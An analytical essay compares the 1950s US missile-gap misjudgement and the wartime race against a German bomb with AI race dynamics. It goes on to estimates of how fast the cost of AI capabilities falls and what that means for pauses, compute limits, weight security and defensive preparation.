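The Soviet Union closed most of its territory to foreigners, and the CIA had no officers there running spies. American U-2 planes photographed parts of the country from 1956. But Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, under pressure from Soviet protests and from officials who hoped for an arms control agreement. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and the flights ended for good.

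With so little information, analysts had to decide what it meant when they found no evidence of missiles. In 1958 a panel of missile experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by the following July, but counted only 15 when it met in August 1959. A working group then reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and saw no sign of them. However, spy planes had not covered large areas of the Soviet Union. The Air Force concluded that the search had missed the missiles, and some officers at its bomber command claimed they were hidden in barns and monasteries.

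Analysts filled the gaps with assumptions about what the Soviet Union wanted. They reasoned that if it wanted to be able to destroy the American bomber force, it would build as many missiles as that required. But the first Soviet ICBM was huge, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a few and wait for the next model. American analysts didn't know this, and because tests of the first model continued, they expected the Soviet Union to deploy it in large numbers.

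Several institutions benefited from the high estimates. A large Soviet force justified a large American one, most of which the Air Force would operate. In 1958, Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, requested a meeting with the head of the CIA and brought Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile. Lanphier said the agency must be missing Soviet tests, because a country couldn't deploy 100 missiles by 1960, as forecast, after only six tests. The CIA's count was right, so his argument was a good reason to doubt the forecast.

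Bias alone doesn't explain who was wrong, though. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so their low forecasts also served their interests. Other agencies dismissed the Navy's missile forecasts partly because the head of naval intelligence had refused to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, but those forecasts turned out to be the best available.

Secrecy within the American government made things worse. From 1959, RAND, which advised the Air Force, received only Air Force estimates. According to Kaplan, RAND's analysts tested their conclusions against an attack with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, and thought they were being cautious. They did not know that other agencies expected about 50.

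### Satellites, a spy and the September estimate

In August 1960 the first successful American reconnaissance satellite, part of a programme called Corona, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. A few photographs could be enough to prove that missiles existed, but to establish that there were hardly any, the CIA needed photographs of most of the places where they could be, and this took another year.

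Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, told the CIA in spring 1961 that the gap was a bluff and that the Soviet ICBM force barely existed. Analysts weren't yet sure they could trust him. In June they cut their estimate but still allowed for 50 to 100 launchers. By September, after more satellite photographs, they believed they had good coverage of over half of the most likely deployment areas. They put the force at 10 to 25 launchers, and only the Air Force objected.

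Kennedy was president by then, and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters in February that he saw no missile gap. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* called the result the administration's first embarrassment. Kennedy later joked, in a recording played at the JFK Library, that he was one of those who had spread the myth, "a patriotic and misguided man".

### What the mistake did to each side

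The alarm of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union, according to Bird and Bird. It went on to build 1,054 land-based ICBMs, the number at which the 1972 agreement froze its force. Sources disagree about how much of this buildup the missile gap caused. McNamara said in a 1967 speech that with more accurate information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed to build so many nuclear weapons. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) gives more weight to bargaining between the White House, Congress and the Air Force, and points out that the government kept expanding the force after it knew the gap was false. A CIA paper, *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), blames the Soviet successes of 1957 for the crisis and claims that the CIA's estimates only contributed, but the agency had a reputation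 to defend.

If Ball is right, a false belief can start a build-up that continues after the belief is corrected, because by then companies have contracts and politicians have made promises. The correction also created a new temptation to strike first. The American Prospect (1994) published notes of a July 1961 meeting at which military and intelligence leaders discussed a surprise attack with Kennedy. It reports that some officials expected the United States to have a large enough missile advantage by late 1963 for a successful first strike. Kennedy never acted on this idea.

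Khrushchev had exaggerated Soviet missile strength because his country was weak. At the JFK Library event, the historian Timothy Naftali said that Soviet records show a government afraid of an American attack and short of money for housing. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut conventional forces and rely on missiles that would take years to build, and he needed to hide Soviet weakness until they were ready. His bluff helped him pressure the United States over Berlin, but it also encouraged the American build-up, which left him further behind.

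In October 1961 the American government announced that it was ahead. It had allies to reassure, since Murrow told colleagues in *U.S. Public Position on our Defense Capability* that many influential people abroad thought the United States was behind. A year later Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. In *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush (1966) interpret this mainly as a quick way to make up for his lack of ICBMs. In *One Hell of a Gamble*, Naftali and Aleksandr Fursenko (1997) put more emphasis on his fear that the United States would invade Cuba. If Horelick and Rush are right, telling a rival that its bluff has failed can be dangerous too.

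### The race against a German bomb

A mistaken belief about a rival also drove the American atomic bomb project. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled Nazi Germany, helped persuade the American government to study atomic weapons because he feared that Germany would build them first. The project became a vast industrial effort in 1942. The historian Mark Walker found in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) that German army officials decided that same year that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Germany never made a comparable effort. In late 1944 captured documents convinced American investigators that there was no German bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan in August 1945. In *Are You Really in a Race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield compares Szilard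 with Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who worked on deterring a Soviet surprise attack and then learned in 1961 how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Belfield warns that thoughtful people who sincerely fear a catastrophe can help start a race against a rival who isn't racing. Szilard's fear was reasonable in 1939, when nobody outside Germany could rule out a German bomb. The decision to continue after late 1944 is harder to blame on ignorance, because the project had other purposes by then.

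### Four combinations of perceived and actual lead

The perceived lead is the margin that decision-makers believe they have. It determines whether a developer is willing to pause or accept the delays that strict security causes. The time available for alignment work before a rival catches up depends on the actual lead, whatever decision-makers believe.

Suppose a developer needs to slow down for six months to do its alignment and security work, and will do so only if it believes its lead is at least six months. Its actual lead is either eight months or two months, and it may believe either one, correctly or not.

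| Perceived lead | Actual lead | What the developer does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 months | Slows down for six months and stays ahead | Nothing needs to, but it may decide to keep the lead instead of using it |
| 2 months | 8 months | Races | It gives up safety work that it had time for, and its haste may make the rival hurry too |
| 8 months | 2 months | Slows down for six months | The rival overtakes it after two months and ends up four months ahead |
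| 2 months | 2 months | Races | There is too little time for the work, and knowing this doesn't create more |

The missile gap is an example of the second row. The third row also has a Cold War example. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviets tested one that August. A developer that overestimates its lead in this way may notice the mistake partway through and resume early, which limits the damage but leaves the safety work unfinished. Better intelligence doesn't help in the last row, where the developer needs either an agreement with its rival or a longer lead.

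The two mistakes also affect security differently. A developer that underestimates its lead will put off strict protection of its weights because it thinks it can't spare the time. A theft could then eliminate the lead it didn't know it had, making its belief true. A developer that overestimates its lead may accept a two-month delay for security and lose first place, although its weights are less likely to be stolen.

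### When assuming the worst is no longer cautious

Kennedy said that if the country had to err, he wanted it "to err on the side of security". For missiles, this meant assuming that the rival was strong. Let q be the probability that the rival really is close, h the harm from holding back if it is, and w the harm from racing if it isn't. Racing is then the better choice when

q > w / (w + h).

In 1960 Americans who believed in the gap thought that holding back could mean losing a nuclear war, while building unnecessary missiles would mostly waste money. If the harm from holding back when the gap is real (h) is 99, and the waste from building when it is not (w) is 1, racing makes sense whenever the chance that the gap is real is above 1%. This calculation leaves out the danger that a build-up will provoke the other side, but it explains why intelligent people could act on such poor evidence.

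With AI, racing unnecessarily could cause the catastrophe that safeguards exist to prevent. If that would be as bad as losing to a rival, a developer should race only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to be close. Someone who considers takeover risk small will set a lower probability threshold, and someone who considers a Chinese victory tolerable will set a higher one. Whatever the threshold, exaggerating the rival's strength to be safe is not cautious, because it makes losing less likely but an unnecessary race more likely.

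### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Satellites settled the missile question because an ICBM of that period needed a large, fixed launch site. Satellites can also photograph data centres and their power plants, but not the models inside the data centres. It could therefore be harder to rule out a rival's secret model than it was to rule out hidden missiles. Inspectors could check how a country uses its largest clusters, as AI 2040's Plan A proposes, but only if the country let them in.

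In another way, AI is much easier to observe than missiles were, because developers release their models and anyone can test them, as British and American government testers did with Kimi K3. The 2026 estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models disagree by months, but a 35-fold error about a released model would be almost impossible to sustain. A release also shows the minimum a rival can do. It is still hard to know what models a company or government keeps to itself, and how fast a rival will improve. The February 1960 missile estimate, which allowed for 10 launchers, was roughly right about the situation at the time but badly wrong about the next 18 months.

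Small errors in estimating a lead may matter more with AI than they did with missiles. Once each side could retaliate after any attack, a few hundred extra missiles made little difference to either side's ability to deter the other. If AI systems speed up AI research, a country that underestimates a rival's progress by three months could face a gap that keeps growing. The formal models give conflicting results on whether more information makes a race safer, but none includes the assumption that a leader is better off with false information.

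### Misjudged rivals and warnings that came true

In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's chief software officer, told the Financial Times that China had in effect already won the AI race, a claim that now looks wrong. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) finds little evidence for a different claim, that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence to dominate the world, and argues that talk of a race could create one. Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers prefer efficient models and adoption is consistent with this finding.

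Still, China did stay close, as some people had warned, and the experts who in 2022 put it three or more years behind were wrong. Anthropic's findings on distillation also partly support Aschenbrenner's warning that American methods would leak.

After the missile gap, American intelligence made the opposite error and underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. The CIA's *NIE 11-8-64* forecast "some hundreds" of Soviet ICBM launchers by the end of the 1960s, but the Soviet Union had more than a thousand by then. Albert Wohlstetter, whose writing at RAND had helped spread the original alarm, argued in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) that American forecasts had underestimated the Soviet build-up for years. After overestimating a rival, an agency may be too slow to warn of a real build-up.

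The warnings about AI that came true were mostly about capability, which outsiders can test. Their accuracy doesn't show that China's leaders want superintelligence or would refuse to slow down. In the 1950s, analysts reasoned in the opposite direction, inferring how many missiles the Soviet Union had from what they thought it wanted.

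## The falling cost of a given capability and the margin over many actors

The United States had only one rival to watch during the missile gap, but an AI developer has many, and its lead over each is different. It might be a month ahead of its nearest competitor, a year ahead of the tenth-best developer and five years ahead of a university laboratory. The shortest lead determines whether it can pause without losing first place, and the longer ones determine how soon a dangerous capability reaches people who have never agreed to any restraint. None of these leads lasts forever, because reaching a given capability costs less every year.

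### Access and performance

The cost of a given capability falls because chips do more arithmetic per dollar and better methods need less arithmetic. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that the same money buys better performance, so the biggest spender keeps moving ahead. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then a student could afford it, but anyone with $1,000 could train a better one.

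Suppose the leader spends k times as much on training as some smaller actor, and the cost of any given capability falls by a factor of r each year. If both have the same methods, the smaller actor reaches each level

log k / log r

years after the leader. With a hundredfold difference in spending and costs falling tenfold a year, the delay is two years. If costs fell 60-fold a year, it would be just over one.

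If each tenfold increase in spending always buys the same improvement in capability, the leader in this example stays two such improvements ahead at either rate of efficiency progress. Faster efficiency progress therefore shortens the lead in months over every smaller actor but does not narrow the gap in capability.

Real leaders can do better than this because they keep increasing their spending and hold some of their methods secret, but they do worse where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost nothing left to gain and everyone else could catch up.

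### Estimates of how fast costs fall

Some estimates concern the cost of training a model and others the cost of using one. The standard older figure for training comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who looked only at pretraining and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher figure for 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis' index, it finds the models that set successive records for reaching that score with the least training compute, and fits a line through them. The median result is a 16-fold fall each year in the compute needed, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. Results for individual scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold,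 a sign that each line rests on few models. The author's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the available estimates and settles on tenfold, with an interval from 2 to 50.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the price of using a model, per token (the small unit of text by which companies charge), fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. But newer models often write many more tokens before they answer, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They found that the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

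Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the fall in cost at 13-fold. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower decline. His quality-adjusted index of list prices for all models on sale fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. He could not establish any fall in the price per completed task.

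| Source | What falls | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a fixed level | 3 |
| Epoch AI | All training compute for a fixed level | 10 |
| MIRI | Lowest training compute for a fixed score | 16 to 60 |
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed score | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test at a fixed score | 5 to 10 |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of reaching a fixed score | 13 |
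| Zhu | Price per token across the market, adjusted for quality | 1.7 |
| Zhu | Price per completed task, adjusted for quality | No fall established |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference between Zhu and the others comes from which models they count. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a score, while Zhu's index also covers expensive models. An economist measuring inflation needs an index like Zhu's. The cheapest model is the better guide to the spread of a dangerous capability, because someone who wants to misuse AI needs only one capable model.

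Zhu's result for completed tasks doesn't contradict the 13-fold figure either. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that define the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, and he accepts that they can't test Epoch AI's estimate.

Prices can also fall when costs don't. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's effective price had fallen 38% since the start of August and Anthropic's 22%. Technology rarely improves that much in six weeks, so competition probably explains most of the drop. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove this effect by looking only at open-weight models, which sell for little more than they cost to run because any company can offer them. After also adjusting for cheaper chips, they found that prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute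 to better algorithms.

A model that takes less compute to train can still be more expensive to use. The MIRI post compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it. But it cost more to run because its price per token was similar and it used many more tokens.

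All these estimates rely on benchmarks, and developers may train newer models on the test questions, deliberately or not. Zhu looked for signs of this in the ten benchmarks that anchor his quality scale and flagged six. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it greatly reduced the estimated fall in price under two of his three statistical methods. The 60-fold figure may have a similar bias, and nobody has corrected for it.

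### Why following costs less than leading

The high training estimates apply to catching up, which is cheaper than going first. A follower can copy methods that work and can often avoid repeating experiments that failed. Distillation alone can save a great deal of compute. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.

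The first model to reach a level may also have used more compute than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in one of the MIRI post's series, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute, though methods had not improved tenfold in a week. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 accounted for the whole result. The author removed both and still got a 16- to 44-fold estimate. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought the method overestimates progress.

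Small actors may benefit less than the averages suggest, because some improvements work better at a large scale. Epoch AI cites experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. At 10¹⁵ operations the transformer needed about a sixth as much compute as the older design, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ about a twenty-sixth. If this pattern holds for much larger models, progress in methods helps the biggest spenders most. But the experiments were tiny by current standards, and Epoch AI thinks that better data also explains much of the progress.

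### From a billion dollars to a million

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability costs $1 billion today. Under the older threefold estimate, and with chip performance per dollar doubling every two years, that cost falls about fourfold a year. The table also shows annual falls of 10-fold and 60-fold. Each row gives the number of years until the cost falls to a given budget, and the actors matched to each budget are rough guesses.

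| Cost of training | Who can now afford it | 4-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | The leading companies and the richest states | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $100 million | Other large technology companies, well-funded start-ups, middle-sized states | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| $10 million | Smaller companies, large research institutes, most other states | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
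| $1 million | Academic groups, major criminal organisations | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| $10,000 | Individuals | 8.3 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

By the time a criminal organisation can afford the capability, a leader still spending $1 billion will have a model that would cost $1 trillion to train today.

The table leaves out staff, data and failed attempts, so the real dates are probably later for actors who have to train their own model. Most won't have to, because once any developer in the upper rows publishes its weights, everyone in the rows below needs only the hardware to run the model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. The lead over individuals therefore depends more on whether a richer developer publishes its weights than on what individuals can afford.

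The newest capabilities are expensive at first, both to train and to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Redwood Research attributes such increases to models completing longer tasks, and estimates that the models still cost only about 3% of what a person would. High prices offer protection only briefly, because Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached level of capability falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

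### A pause, a lock and a treaty

If two leaders agree to pause, the nearest actor outside the agreement limits how long they can wait. Suppose the tenth-best developer spends a thirtieth as much on training as each leader. By the earlier formula, it would reach their level in about two and a half years if costs fall fourfold a year, 18 months if they fall tenfold, and ten months if they fall 60-fold. It might take longer, since the leaders would no longer release better models for it to learn from. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that if the United States and China halted together, another country would catch up in a couple of years.

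A fixed limit on computing power, such as the proposed 10²⁴ operations per training run, also loosens over time. If training became ten times more efficient each year, a run of that size would in two years produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁶ operations does now. To keep the limit equally strict, the signatories would have to cut it to 10²² operations or stop research into more efficient training, some of which people can do on small computers.

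Enforcement also gets harder. At 2025 prices, $1 million buys about 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, twice the number that the proposal allows outside monitored sites. If a training run that used all 32 needed only a quarter as many a year later, it would fit under that limit.

Security loses value in a similar way, because protecting a model's weights delays a thief only until it can train an equivalent model itself. With costs falling tenfold a year, stealing the weights saves an actor with a hundredth of the leader's budget at most two years, and a close rival a few months. Security therefore delays small groups the longest, and they are also the easiest to keep out. Keeping out states takes much stronger protection, which causes less delay if the state is close behind.

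Bargaining gets harder as more actors become capable, because more governments and companies have to agree. If each party independently has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 81% with two parties and 35% with ten. Late signatories can also demand more, because the limits others have already accepted are worth little unless they join. AI 2040's Plan A avoids some of these problems by controlling the supply of chips, which restrains countries that never signed. This works as long as dangerous training runs need more chips than a country or company can secretly collect.

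### Using the interval before wide access

One response is to accept that a capability will spread and prepare for it. Pilz and colleagues point out that the biggest spenders will usually discover a dangerous capability first, which leaves a critical period before malicious or careless actors have it. They want developers to test their models for such capabilities, assess what will happen when others get them, and tell governments early. Defenders can use the time to repair software, prepare emergency services or build other protections.

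Whether the interval is long enough depends on which cost estimate is right. Suppose a defence takes three years to build, and the danger becomes serious once groups with $1 million can train the model. If the cost starts at $1 billion and falls fourfold a year, the defence is ready two years early. If it falls tenfold a year, the defence is ready just in time, and if it falls 60-fold, about 16 months late. If the developer takes six months to notice what its model can do, the defence is ready six months later in each case. If someone publishes the weights after a year, the defence is two years late even without that delay, however fast the cost of training falls.

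Some defences also take much longer than others. Open-weight models trail by four to seven months at hacking, which may be enough time for a software company to fix its products but not for every hospital to install the fixes. Protection against a new biological weapon could require vaccines, equipment and factories, and little of that could be done in a few months.

The interval is a lead over the many actors who might misuse a model, which can differ from the lead over the nearest rival. A developer with two equal competitors could be two years ahead of most of the world. The three could use that time for defence even if none of them dared to pause. But all three would have to keep their weights secure and unpublished, so the length of the interval would depend on the least careful of them.

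### Whether leaders could defend everyone else

A more optimistic argument starts from the performance effect. When a criminal group finally gets a model that can find flaws in software, the leaders will have much better ones and could have found the same flaws years earlier. They will also have more chips, so even where performance has reached a ceiling and everyone's models are equally good, they can run far more copies or run them faster. On this view, wide access is tolerable as long as the best-resourced developers stay ahead and use their advantage to protect others.

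This is most plausible for cybersecurity, where a defender can repair a flaw before an attacker finds it. Pilz and colleagues doubt that it works everywhere. For example, a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. In such a field the attacker needs to succeed only once, and a defender's lead in capability doesn't offset that advantage. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments watch for such capabilities and prepare to restrict their spread.

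Frontier developers may not be the first to reach a given capability. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same period. Another specialised biological model could need as little compute, in which case a small laboratory might reach a dangerous capability before any frontier developer had thought to test for it.

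Defending everyone also conflicts with burning the lead. While a leader pauses training, it stops gaining from the performance effect, but everyone else still gains from the access effect. In the example with a hundredfold difference in spending and costs falling tenfold a year, an actor that didn't pause would halve the capability gap in one year and close it in two. The leader could regain most of its advantage with one new training run, like the country ahead only in compute. Until then, it would have to defend others with its existing models. If it trusted them with the work, it could run many more copies on the chips left idle by the pause.
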